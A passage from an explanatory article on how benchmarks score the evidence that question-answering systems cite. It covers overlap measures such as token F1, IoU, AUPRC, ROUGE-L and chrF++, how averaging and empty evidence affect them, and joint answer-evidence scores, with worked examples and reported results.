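One option is to take a fixed number of words. haspi takes the five words with the highest weights, because people marked about five words on average in the dataset it uses. This would work badly for the bridge, where five tokens can cover at most half of the gold evidence, so the IoU could never exceed 0.5 and even a perfect ranking would count as a miss. Brinner and Zarrieß instead trained a small model to predict what percentage of each review to keep.

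DeYoung and colleagues avoid the decision by using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The program sorts the tokens by weight and adds them to the cited evidence one at a time, starting with the heaviest. After each step k it calculates the precision P(k) and the recall R(k). A common way to calculate the area is:

AUPRC = sum over k of (R(k) − R(k−1)) × P(k)

Only tokens in the gold evidence raise recall, so only they add to the sum, and they add more when fewer wrong tokens come before them. Suppose the four heaviest tokens in the first paragraph about the bridge are, in order, "reopened", "1974", "bridge" and "closed". "Reopened" and "1974" are in the gold evidence, and each adds 0.1 × 1. "Bridge" is not, so it adds nothing. "Closed" adds 0.1 × 3/4, because three of the four tokens are in the gold evidence. The total so far is 0.275, and the program continues through all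 27 tokens.

A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1. A random ranking scores about the share of tokens in the gold evidence, 10/27, or 0.37, for this paragraph. That share varies greatly between datasets, so AUPRC means little without it. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) reported that random weights scored 0.014 on articles about clinical trials, where the evidence is a tiny part of the text, and 0.594 on short commonsense questions.

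The tested systems are now outdated, but their results show why the comparison with random weights is necessary. One method scored 0.506 on the clinical trials, which is far above chance, and 0.606 on the commonsense questions, which is barely above chance.

### Evidence that a model writes out

Language models often quote their evidence, and the quotation may not be exact. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked models to follow every claim in an answer with the name of a document and a verbatim snippet from it. The snippets often differed from the document by a few words.

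The researchers compared the snippets with the gold evidence using three measures. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

precision = LCS / number of words in the cited text

recall = LCS / number of words in the gold evidence

The usual score is the F1 of the two. Jaccard similarity has the same form as IoU, but it compares the sets of different words in the two texts, so repeats don't count:

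Jaccard = words in both texts / words in either text

chrF++ compares short sequences of characters, usually one to six characters long, together with single words and pairs of words. It averages the precision P and the recall R over all these lengths and combines them in a formula that gives recall more weight:

chrF++ = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

The measures differ most in how they score small misquotations and changes of order. Suppose a model writes "closed for repair in 1974 and reopened two years later", where the annotated evidence has "repairs". ROUGE-L is 0.9 because nine of the ten words match in order. Jaccard is 9/11, or 0.82, because "repair" and "repairs" count as two different words. The chrF++ score drops very little because the two words share most of their character sequences.

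If the model writes the sentence with the events reversed, "reopened in 1974 and closed for repairs two years later", Jaccard is 1. ROUGE-L falls to 0.6 because only six words can be matched in the same order. chrF++ also falls, but all the words and six of the nine word pairs still match. ROUGE-L is the most sensitive of the three to this error, but even a score of 0.6 would look like a decent quotation.

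The choice of measure affects results on real data too. Two of the three datasets that Yeginbergen and colleagues used had no gold snippets, so they used GPT-5.4-mini to extract them. They checked this method on the third dataset, which covers biomedical questions and already had human-marked evidence. The extracted spans scored above 90% on ROUGE-L and chrF++, but 85% on the F1 of shared tokens.

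Another way to handle misquotations is to correct them before scoring. If a snippet does not occur in the cited document, Yeginbergen and colleagues replace it with the most similar passage there, using a Jaccard threshold of 0.7. This would correct "repair" to "repairs". It would also replace the reversed sentence with the original, since their Jaccard similarity is 1. The reader would then see a true quotation, but the score would no longer reflect the model's mistake.

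With this correction, the snippet score of the small open model Qwen3-8B rose from 12.80 to 61.87 on a dataset of ambiguous factual questions. Its score for citing the right documents also rose, from 33.87 to 80.98. Correcting the words in a snippet can't change which document the model cited, so most of the snippet gain probably came from something else. On the biomedical questions, the snippet score of another small model, Gemma-3-12B, fell from 28.84 to 20.90.

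Yeginbergen and colleagues also tried to prevent misquotations altogether. As the model writes a snippet, a program limits each next word to those that continue a verbatim passage from the document. Because the snippet is an exact span of the document, a scorer can usually find its position and use the measures for systems that point to their evidence instead of quoting it.

### Averages over many questions

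A benchmark has to combine the results from many questions into one number. It can calculate F1 for each question and average the scores, which is often called a macro average. Or it can pool the tokens from all questions and calculate F1 once, which gives a micro average.

Suppose a system cites "reopened two years later" for the question about the bridge and, for another question, cites exactly the 100 tokens of gold evidence. Averaging F1 over the two questions gives 0.79. Pooling the tokens gives 104 shared tokens, 104 cited tokens and 110 gold tokens, for an F1 of 0.97. The poor citation barely lowers the pooled score because the longer passage supplies most of the tokens.

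HotpotQA, ExpMRC and the SQuAD script all average per question, while ferret calculates both averages. The per-question average seems better for judging citations, because a long, accurate citation for one question doesn't help someone who asked a different one.

Average F1 can be lower than both average precision and average recall. This can look like a mistake, because F1 lies between precision and recall in any single comparison. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority on yes/no questions, the average precision was 0.647, the average recall was 0.726 and the average F1 was 0.617. If one citation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, each has an F1 of only 0.33. Their average F1 is therefore 0.33, while their average precision and average recall are both 0.6.

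The same choice arises for weighted tokens. haspi reports ranking scores both per post and pooled over all posts. Pooling ranks the words of all posts together, so a system can lose points because its weights are generally higher in one post than in another, even if it ranks the words within each post perfectly.

### Questions with no evidence

About 10% of the answers in QASPER are that the paper does not answer the question. These answers have no gold evidence, so the system should cite nothing. When it does cite nothing, the formula for F1 gives 0/0.

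The SQuAD script gives a score of 1 if both sides of the comparison are empty and 0 if only one is. When the annotated evidence is empty, a system therefore scores 0 whether it cites a single token or the entire text.

This rule favours systems that cite nothing when in doubt. A correct empty response always gets the full score, while a good citation usually gets less because its boundaries differ from the annotators'. Lee, in a student report at Stanford University, exploited this imbalance in SQuAD by biasing a model towards giving no answer, which raised its F1 by 4.13 points. The same incentive applies to evidence because it is part of the formula. QASPER's unanswerable questions have no evidence, and neither do about 3% of its answerable ones, so a system that never cited anything would get an evidence F1 of about 13 out of 100 under this rule.

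A benchmark can avoid this by reporting separate scores for questions with and without gold evidence, as the SQuAD script does for questions with and without answers.

### What each measure rewards and ignores

| Measure | Rewards | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Citing exactly what the annotators marked | How close a near miss was |
| F1 over sentences or paragraphs | Finding the right units without adding others | Where in the unit the evidence is |
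| Token F1, by position | Covering the marked tokens with little extra text | Whether the tokens are connected, and the same words elsewhere in the text |
| Token F1, by words | Using the same words as the gold evidence | Word order and where the words come from |
| IoU F1 with a threshold of 0.5 | Finding whole passages with roughly the right edges | All differences on the same side of the threshold |
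| AUPRC | Giving the marked tokens the highest weights | How many tokens to cite, and whether they are connected |
| ROUGE-L | Writing the same words in the same order | Gaps between the matching words |
| Jaccard | Using the same set of words | Word order and repetition |
| chrF++ | Writing similar words and short phrases | The order of longer phrases |

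## When does a high overlap score go with evidence that does not support the answer?

Two more citations from the bridge text show that overlap scores can rank evidence in the wrong order. Suppose one system cites "closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened". All seven tokens are in the gold evidence, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.7 and its token F1 is 0.82. But the citation leaves out how long the repairs took, so a reader can't work out that the bridge reopened in 1976.

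Another system cites the whole first paragraph. A reader can get the year from it in a few seconds, but 17 of its 27 tokens lie outside the gold evidence. The citation's F1 is 0.54, and its IoU is 0.37, below the 0.5 threshold that DeYoung and colleagues use for a match. By contrast, the seven-token fragment counts as a match because its IoU is 0.7.

| Citation | Tokens | Token F1 | IoU | Can a reader derive 1976? |
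|---|---|---|---|---|
| "closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened" | 7 | 0.82 | 0.70 | No |
| "in 1974 and reopened two years later" | 7 | 0.82 | 0.70 | Yes, by assuming that the bridge closed in 1974 |
| "reopened two years later" | 4 | 0.57 | 0.40 | No |
| The whole first paragraph | 27 | 0.54 | 0.37 | Yes |

Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept the paragraph also accepts both fragments that fail. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark on cultural errors in text, sets its IoU threshold by asking a language model whether pairs of spans point to the same error. The best threshold was 0.2, well below the usual 0.5. That may suit a task where the spans only have to point to the same error, but at 0.2 even "two years later" would match the gold evidence for the bridge.

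### Every token counts the same

This happens because the formulas give every token the same weight. The first two citations in the table get the same score because each lacks three of the ten gold tokens. A reader can guess the missing words "closed for repairs" in one citation, but not "two years later" in the other.

Evidence can score high even when one missing word reverses its meaning. Suppose the gold evidence is "The council did not approve the toll in 1988", and a model quotes it without the "not". The quotation now has the opposite meaning, but eight of the nine words match, so the word-level F1 is 0.94. Dropping "in" instead would give the same score.

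Scorers often tolerate small differences on purpose. *EPPC-OASIS* (2026), which extracts evidence from messages between patients and clinicians, accepts a span if its Jaccard similarity to a gold span is at least 0.6. The stated reason is that models may include or leave out punctuation or short function words "without altering clinical meaning". This is usually true, but leaving out "no" can reverse the meaning. If the gold evidence were "no sign of infection" and a system cited "sign of infection", the similarity would be 0.75 and the citation would pass.

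Text can share many words with the right text just because it is on the same topic. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) scored answers to questions about health records by token overlap and with a language model as judge. With one search method, 9.6% of the responses contained at least half of the expected answer's tokens, but the judge accepted only 1.2%. According to the paper, this happened because some responses repeated the question's vocabulary without answering it. The test set was small and the scores were for answers rather than citations, but I expect the same problem with evidence.

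An overlap score could give more weight to numbers, names and negations, but the right weights depend on the question. For the question "Why did the bridge close?", "repairs" would be the deciding word and "two years later" would be irrelevant. Choosing the weights would require judging what supports each answer, and the main reason to use an overlap score is to avoid that judgement.

Requiring systems to cite whole sentences is an easier partial remedy, because a citation can then no longer stop mid-sentence, just before the words that matter. The choice of threshold also matters less. *FiD-Ex* (2020), whose models select sentences, reports that IoU F1 was very close to an F1 that required exact sentence matches. But when the evidence spans two sentences, a citation can still omit the one that matters.

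### Too short and too long

F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, so a citation with missing text can score the same as one with extra text. If a citation contains all the gold evidence but is twice as long, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. If it contains only half of the gold evidence and nothing else, precision and recall swap and the F1 is again 0.67. The long citation is sufficient whenever the gold evidence is and only takes a little longer to read, whereas the short one may not support the answer at all.

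Extra text can even raise the score. Since F1 is 2 × |C ∩ G| / (|C| + |G|), adding one token to C adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the token is in the gold evidence. On average, this raises F1 if the token's chance of being in the gold evidence is more than half the current F1. Weak systems therefore benefit most from padding, since the chance must exceed only 20% when F1 is 0.4, but 45% when F1 is 0.9.

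*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports a small example from a competition on marking translation errors in Arabic dialects. Widening the marked spans raised the score by 0.0090 under the competition's overlap measure, but by only 0.0019 under a stricter one. The stricter measure comes from *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which argues that some widely used techniques are unsuitable for evaluating translation error detection. The measure gives partial credit for partial overlap, and *Beyond Prompts* (2026) notes that this avoids a related measure's preference for longer spans.

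Some scoring rules ignore length almost entirely. *STaR-DRO* (2026) counts a cited span and a marked span as a match if either contains all the tokens of the other. Under this rule, the whole first paragraph about the bridge matches, as it probably should, but so does the single word "in". In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) propose a measure for locating false statements in AI-generated text. It accepts any span inside a marked one. When they cut the marked text down to single characters, this measure still gave a perfect score of 1, while character F1 fell to 0.057.

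Belikova and Rykov offer their measure as a complement to overlap scores. This makes some sense for errors, because someone who knows where an error is can look at the words around it, but a citation is supposed to save the reader from having to check the surrounding words.

Length also matters in comparisons of current models. Recski and colleagues tested Mistral Small on their research-paper passages with a default prompt and one that encouraged broader selections. Word-level F1 was almost the same, at 46.9 with the default prompt and 46.6 with the broader one. But the model's selections fully covered only 14 of the 78 gold spans with the default prompt, compared with 38 with the broader one.

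With the broader prompt, precision fell from 40.4 to 34.2, and the model cited nothing in only 35 of the 100 passages, although 53 contained no gold evidence. Someone who needs complete passages would probably accept this, but someone using the system to filter out irrelevant search results would not. The F1 scores do not help either of them choose between the prompts.

Ranking the systems by how many gold spans they covered in full would change the order considerably. The system with the best F1 (53.6) covered 28. Nemotron-120B with the broader prompt covered 46, but its F1 was only 40.7.

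### Comparing systems at the same length

One way to remove the effect of length is to make every system select the same amount of text. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, do this for systems that give each token a weight. If the annotators marked k tokens in a text, they take the k tokens with the highest weights as the system's evidence. They call the resulting score D-Token-F1. Because C and G are the same size, precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of shared tokens divided by k.

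Comparing overlap scores with those of a random selection makes them easier to interpret. A random selection should score about the share of the text that the annotators marked. It scored 0.222 on biology abstracts and 0.312 on film reviews, while a model trained on human-marked evidence scored 0.509 on the abstracts and 0.626 on the reviews.

Brinner and Zarrieß also report an F1 averaged over 19 lengths, from 5% to 95% of the text. On the abstracts, the random selection scored 0.255 and the trained model 0.406, a gap about half as large as with matched lengths. The average includes lengths at which no system can do well. For example, if annotators marked 22% of a text and a system has to select 95% of it, even a perfect ranking gets an F1 of about 0.38. On the film reviews, the order of the methods hardly changes between the two measures, so the main benefit of matching lengths there is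 a clearer scale.

The method tells the system how much evidence to select, which a system in real use has to decide for itself, and it works only if the system can rank tokens. It also still weights all tokens equally. For the bridge question, the selections "of work. It closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened" and "in 1974 and reopened two years later. A toll was" are both ten tokens long, like the gold evidence, and both score 0.7. But a reader can get 1976 only from the second, because it includes "two years later".

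### How far a simple rule gets

A system can get a high evidence score without being able to recognise whether a sentence supports its answer. In 2021, Cui and colleagues had a language model predict the answer to each question in ExpMRC, then cited the sentence that contained the predicted answer. On the SQuAD test set, this rule reached an evidence F1 of 89.6, compared with 92.9 for people. A model they trained to predict evidence reached only 76.1, although its training examples came from word matching rather than human annotators.

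The models are long outdated, but the rule still shows what the benchmark measures. On the development sets, Cui and colleagues also tested what the rule would score if it always had the correct answer. The table compares this with the ceiling for systems that cite single sentences:

| Part of ExpMRC | Rule with predicted answer | Rule with correct answer | Best whole sentence | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
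| English Wikipedia (SQuAD) | 85.4 | 88.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Chinese Wikipedia (CMRC 2018) | 77.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 94.6 |
| English school exams | 48.0 | 49.9 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Chinese school exams | 63.2 | 66.8 | 89.1 | 95.7 |

(The exam questions are multiple choice, and the answer may not occur in the passage. The predicted-answer column there shows a rule that cites the sentence sharing the most words with the question and the chosen answer.)

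On SQuAD, the rule scored 6.7 points below people on the development set. Wrong answers account for 2.8 of those points, choosing the wrong sentence for 3.4, and citing a whole sentence instead of the exact span for 0.5. A system could therefore improve its evidence score noticeably by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at choosing evidence.

A score of 85 could mean that a system chose sentences nearly perfectly on the Chinese Wikipedia questions, but on SQuAD it would be slightly below the simple rule's score.

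The exam questions are more informative, because the rule does badly on them even with the correct answer. A system could not score 85 on the English exams by word matching alone.

The rule often cites good evidence, since a Wikipedia sentence containing the answer usually states the relevant fact. But if the answer were "Berlin", it could just as easily cite a sentence about Berlin's nightlife. If a system wrongly answered that the bridge reopened in 1974, the rule would cite the sentence about the repairs and get an evidence F1 of 0.95. If the system answered correctly, the rule would cite the unmarked sentence "It reopened in 1976." and score at most 0.29.

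An evidence score is therefore hard to interpret without a simple rule's score and the best realistically possible score on the same questions. Newer work sometimes reports only one of these. In *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions about clinical trials, and their best method had an evidence F1 of 62.2. The model scored 95.8 when they gave it the gold evidence, so most of the gap between 62.2 and a perfect score is not due to awkward scoring. None of the six setups they compare is a simple rule, so it is hard to tell how good 62.2 is.

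Monajatipoor and colleagues also measure how often the model selects the annotated sentence or span, because the model can score reasonably well on text overlap while citing only part of the correct span.

### A score that rose when passages were split

Changes to a system can also raise its overlap score without helping it find better evidence. This happened in the 2006 Genomics Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Systems answered biology questions by returning up to 1,000 ranked passages from 162,259 journal articles. Experts had marked the parts of the passages that answered each question.

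*TREC 2006 Genomics Track Overview* (Hersh, Cohen and colleagues, 2006) describes a passage score that a program computed by going down the ranked list of passages. At each passage that overlapped the gold evidence, the program divided the number of gold characters returned so far by the total number of characters returned so far. Each gold passage the system missed added a zero, and the score for the question was the average of these values.

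One group claimed that it had doubled its low score by cutting its passages in half and changing nothing else. Hersh and colleagues don't explain how, but the formula makes the claim plausible. Suppose a question has ten gold passages and a system finds only one of them, returning a 200-character passage whose middle 100 characters are gold. The score is (0.5 + 9 × 0) / 10, or 0.05. If the system returns the same text as two 100-character passages, half of each is gold, so each adds 0.5. The score is now (0.5 + 0.5 + 9 × 0) / 11, or 0.09.

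The split raises the score because it adds a second good value without changing the number of zeros. A system that had found all ten passages would have no zeros, so it would gain nothing from the split. This is consistent with the group's low score.

Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2007), in *TREC 2007 Genomics Track Overview*, call the old measure "problematic" and replace it as the main passage score. The new measure treats each character as a separate document in the ranked list. Splitting a passage no longer affects the score because the characters stay in the same order.

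The new measure gave substantially different results from the old one, with a correlation of only 0.656 across the 66 sets of results submitted in 2007. All the runs with the highest passage scores in 2006 used trimmed passages. Under the new measure in 2007, three groups reported that trimming raised their scores by 4% to 7%, one found no effect, and another's score fell by 41%. Trimming can help a reader, but the old scores could not separate that benefit from the effects of the formula.

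### Why people still use overlap scores

The main advantages of overlap scores are practical. Once the gold evidence exists, scoring another system takes almost no work because no person or model has to judge each new citation, and anyone with the same program and data gets the same result. Hersh and colleagues published their 2007 scoring program for this purpose.

Expert judgements of relevance can vary widely. For a 2006 question about the gene behind Huntington's disease, two experts read the same 1,000 passages. One considered 580 of them relevant and the other only 19. If every new system needed a fresh judgement, a change of judge could easily affect the scores more than any difference between the systems. With fixed gold evidence, all systems are at least scored against the same choices, even if those choices are debatable.

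A fault in a formula is also easier to find and correct than one in a person's judgement. Hersh and colleagues could recalculate the 2006 results with the new measure without asking the experts to reread anything.

Harmless differences in how evidence is divided into spans also have little effect on overlap scores. In an example from Recski and colleagues, 10 irrelevant characters separate two gold spans of 45 characters each. A system that cites all 100 characters as one span has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.

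Overlap scores work best for comparing versions of one system on the same questions, provided the versions cite similar amounts of text. A developer who wants to test fifty small changes in an afternoon has few other options, and can then read a sample of the citations to check that the winning version didn't score higher just by citing longer passages.

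## Why can the answer be right and the evidence wrong, and how are the two scored together?

A system that cites evidence also gives an answer, and either can be wrong while the other is right. For the bridge question there are four cases:

| | Right evidence | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1976, citing "closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later" | 1976, citing "A toll was charged until 1988." |
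| Wrong answer | 1974, citing "closed for repairs in 1974 and reopened two years later" | 1988, citing "A toll was charged until 1988." |

Three of these outputs contain a mistake, and in two of them a reader who checks the citation can catch the wrong answer. If the system answers 1974 and cites the repairs, the reader can add two years to get the right answer. If it answers 1988 and cites the toll, the reader can see that 1988 has nothing to do with the reopening. But if it answers 1976 and cites the toll, checking the citation gives the reader a reason to reject a correct answer.

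*VisProve* (2026) describes cases from a system that answers questions about scientific papers and draws boxes around its evidence. The system answered one question about a chart correctly but put its box over the text beside the chart. Another question required both an introductory passage and a later figure. The system cited only the page with the introduction and got two ion species wrong.

Some of the "wrong" evidence in the figures below may be good evidence that nobody marked.

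### Why answers and evidence come apart

Some questions have a shortcut, a way to get the right answer without the reasoning they were meant to require. One HotpotQA question asks which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra". The gold evidence comes from two paragraphs, one listing Dave Parker among the Pirates and one giving his nickname. A system can answer from the nickname alone, because nobody else in the text has it. If it cites only the sentence it used, the answer is right but half of the gold evidence is missing, and the reader can't confirm that Parker played for the Pirates.

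Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, tested for shortcuts with a model meant for questions that need only one passage. The model scored an answer F1 of 64.6 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on their own dataset, which they designed to exclude such questions. The model is outdated, but the result suggests that a system can answer many HotpotQA questions without using all the gold evidence.

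A model may also know part of the answer from its training. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid two sentences in long book texts. In one version, the first sentence says a character is vegan and the second says brandade is a fish dish. The question is which character cannot eat brandade. A model that already knows what brandade is needs only the first sentence.

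Across such tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 64.6% of the time and the sentence about the food only 21.4% of the time, which is consistent with it relying on its own knowledge of food. But the older o3-mini cited the food sentence more often (88.4%, compared with 54.9% for the character sentence), which knowledge from training doesn't explain. GPT-5 cited each sentence more than 95% of the time.

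Banerjee and colleagues then made the second sentence false, for example by stating that falafel contains minced lamb. A model that relies on its training should now get the question wrong. The researchers conclude that the gap between right answers and right answers with complete evidence tends to widen when the text contradicts known facts. In their results, however, the gap narrowed for the three models with downloadable weights. GLM-5.2 fell from 79% to 72% on right answers, but only from 73% to 70% on right answers with complete evidence. This would be expected if some of its right answers with incomplete evidence had depended on outside knowledge.

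Older systems had a further problem because separate parts of the model predicted the answer and the evidence. In the 2018 HotpotQA baseline, one part marks the start and end of the answer, and another decides whether each sentence is evidence. The parts share some layers and train together, but nothing requires the answer to lie in a sentence chosen as evidence. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined an improved 2019 version and found that 11.55% of its answers lay outside the sentences it cited. Current language models usually write the answer and the citations in one output, but this doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the cited text.

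A wrong answer with the right evidence often means the system found the passage but couldn't do the reasoning. One type of question from Ho and colleagues asks, for example, whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The question names both films, so the relevant sentences are fairly easy to find. Their 2020 baseline had an evidence F1 of 89.2 on these questions but an answer F1 of 20.5.

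### Two formulas for a joint score

Suppose one system gets both the answer and the evidence right on half of the questions and both wrong on the rest. Another gets only the answer right on half of the questions and only the evidence right on the other half. Both systems average 50 out of 100 on answers and 50 on evidence, but the second never gives a right answer that a reader can verify. A joint score combines answer and evidence for each question before averaging, so the first system gets 50 and the second gets 0.

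For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues multiply the precisions and the recalls, and then calculate F1:

joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

For ExpMRC, Cui and colleagues multiply the two F1 values:

joint score = answer F1 × evidence F1

On the multiple-choice exam questions, the answer's part of the product is 1 if the system chose the right option and 0 if not.

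The HotpotQA and ExpMRC formulas can give the same output different scores. Suppose the right answer is "Andrew Wood" and the gold evidence is one sentence. A system answers "Wood" and cites the gold sentence plus an irrelevant one. Its answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and its evidence has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so each has an F1 of 0.67. HotpotQA multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, which gives a joint precision and joint recall of 0.5 and a joint F1 of 0.50. ExpMRC multiplies the two F1 scores, which gives 0.44.

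Now suppose there are two gold sentences and the system cites only one of them. Evidence precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is again 0.67, so the ExpMRC score is still 0.44. But joint precision is now 1 and joint recall is 0.25, which gives a HotpotQA score of 0.40.

Dividing one formula by the other shows when this happens. Write P and R for precision and recall, with "a" for the answer and "e" for the evidence:

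HotpotQA score / ExpMRC score = (Pa + Ra) × (Pe + Re) / (2 × (Pa × Pe + Ra × Re))

The ratio is above 1 if precision is higher than recall for either the answer or the evidence and lower for the other. It is below 1 if the same measure is higher for both. It equals 1 if precision equals recall for either part, so the formulas always agree on multiple-choice questions.

It's hard to see why an answer that is too short should partly make up for a citation that is too long. The ExpMRC formula therefore seems slightly better, although the difference will be small if most answers are completely right or completely wrong.

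HotpotQA also has a joint exact match, which is 1 only if the answer and the set of cited sentences both match exactly. In 2018, the baseline got the answer exactly right for 45.5% of the test questions, and both the answer and the sentences exactly right for 12.0%, so only about a quarter of its exactly right answers came with exactly the right evidence. The baseline's joint F1 was 41.4.

Joint scores fall as benchmarks add more parts. Ho and colleagues ask systems for an answer, the sentences they cite for it, and the reasoning written as triples, such as (John Cecil the 7th Earl, father, John Cecil the 6th Earl). They multiply the three precisions together and the three recalls together, then calculate the joint F1 from the two products. Their 2020 baseline had F1 scores of 43.9 on answers, 65.3 on cited sentences and 14.9 on triples, but a joint F1 of 5.4. People averaged 66.7 on the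 joint score, although they scored above 75 on every part. A joint score of 60 would therefore be close to human performance on this benchmark, but mediocre on a two-part benchmark that people find easy.

### A large gap on exams and a small one on Wikipedia

ExpMRC's results show how much the gap depends on the questions. None of the system scores in this table are current, since the newest is from 2023. The later scores come from the leaderboard on ExpMRC's website.

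| Test set | System | Answer | Evidence F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE+ (English exams) | BERT-large with a sentence-matching rule, 2021 | 68.1 | 42.5 | 31.3 |
| RACE+ | BERT-large trained to predict evidence, 2021 | 70.4 | 41.3 | 30.8 |
| RACE+ | Best entry, July 2023 | 75.9 | 58.8 | 50.9 |
| RACE+ | People | 93.6 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| SQuAD (English Wikipedia) | BERT-large citing the sentence with its answer, 2021 | 92.3 | 89.6 | 83.6 |
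| SQuAD | Best entry, June 2023 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 84.4 |
| SQuAD | People | 91.3 | 92.9 | 84.7 |

On SQuAD, a system that finds the answer in the passage has usually found the evidence too. On RACE+, the right option may not appear in the passage, and the system can also guess from the four options. A system that could work out the answer to 60% of the questions and guessed the rest at random would be right about 70% of the time, but the evidence it cited for its lucky guesses need not support them.

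The joint score also makes it possible to calculate how good the evidence was when the answer was right. Wrong answers add nothing to the joint score on multiple-choice questions, so:

average evidence F1 on right answers = joint score / share of right answers

For the sentence-matching rule on RACE+, the average evidence score on right answers is 31.3 / 0.681, or 46.0. The rest of the overall evidence score comes from wrong answers, which average (42.5 − 31.3) / 0.319, or 35.1. The system's evidence was somewhat better when its answer was right, but still poor. The best entry from 2023 averaged 67.0 on its right answers.

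The joint score can't be worked out from the answer and evidence scores alone. With 68.1% right answers and an average evidence F1 of 42.5, it could be anywhere from 10.6 to 42.5, depending on how much of the good evidence accompanies right answers.

A result from the Chinese exams, C3, shows the pairing change. On the development set, the model that Cui and colleagues trained to predict evidence beat the sentence-matching rule on both answers and evidence, but its joint score was slightly lower:

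| System (2021) | Answer | Evidence F1 | Joint score | Evidence F1 on right answers | Evidence F1 on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-matching rule | 73.1 | 63.2 | 50.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Trained model | 76.4 | 64.3 | 50.7 | 66.4 | 57.6 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other three. The trained model's evidence was worse than the rule's for right answers but much better for wrong ones. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked the predictions.

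One likely reason is that the rule uses the chosen answer to pick evidence, so a wrong answer often leads it to a sentence about that answer. The trained model predicts evidence with a separate part, which can find the gold evidence even when the part that chooses the answer gets it wrong.

The 0.2-point drop in the joint score, about one question out of 505, is too small to be a good reason to prefer the rule. But the trained model didn't give more right answers with good evidence, as someone who saw only the first two columns would expect it to.

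### The gap in current models

In May 2026, Ma and colleagues reported a joint score for 20 models on their PDF benchmark. The score is the percentage of questions on which both the answer and the evidence pass. The answer passes if a language model acting as judge gives it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence passes if the judge gives it at least 4 out of 5 for supporting the answer, or if the cited boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements.

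Systems with similar answer scores had very different joint scores. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 on answers, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its joint score was 17.5 against Gemini's 76.0. The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 72.3 on answers and 22.5 jointly. In one example, it answered correctly, but its boxes contained blank space or only part of the evidence.

The difference between the two scores doesn't equal the share of right answers with wrong evidence, because the answer score averages the judge's ratings, while the joint score counts each answer as either right or not. An answer score of 80 out of 100 could mean that every answer got 4 out of 5, in which case all would count as right in the joint score, or that half got 5 and half got 3, in which case only half would.

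Ma and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Right answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong element made up between 34.8% and 51.7% of a model's failures. Boxes drawn imprecisely around the right element made up only 1.0% to 5.0%, so imprecise boxes are not the main reason for the gap. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

Lower image resolution may explain some of the low joint scores of the models with downloadable weights. In the main test, these models received shrunken page images, while GPT-5.4 received full-resolution pages and Gemini received the PDF files. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B page images with half as many pixels, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its joint score fell from 22.5 to 11.8.

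Allowing the judge to accept unmarked evidence also raised GPT-5.4's joint score. The model found only 31.0% of the crucial elements on average, so at most 52% of the questions could have passed the 60% requirement. At least 7 of the 59.0 points in its joint score must therefore have come from the judge's ratings.

Banerjee and colleagues measured the gap on text, so models only had to cite line numbers. Each question needed two to four facts from different news articles. The models received all the necessary articles mixed with 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. An answer passed if it matched the right answer, and the evidence passed only if the model cited every gold line. Since both measures are shares of questions, the published figures are enough to work out all four cases:

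| Model | Both right | Only answer right | Only evidence right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 58% | 8% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 74% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 50% | 12% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30% | 58.5% | 5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2% | 52% | 1% | 45% |

The first three rows use only 50 questions, so each question is worth two points. The last two rows use 200. Stronger models have since replaced several of these and could score quite differently.

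When only the answer is right, the evidence is mostly incomplete. Banerjee and colleagues report that models often gave the right answer but cited only one of the facts they needed. In a simpler test of theirs, the question is which wearable a Mumbai company launched. One line says that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand, and another says that the company is based in Mumbai. A reader who sees only the first line cannot tell whether FitBand is the right answer.

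Models can cite both lines when the task is easy. In that test, when only about 2,000 tokens of unrelated one-sentence facts surrounded the two lines, every leading model tested got both the answer and the evidence right at least 98% of the time. A model's gap between answer accuracy and evidence accuracy therefore varies with the task.

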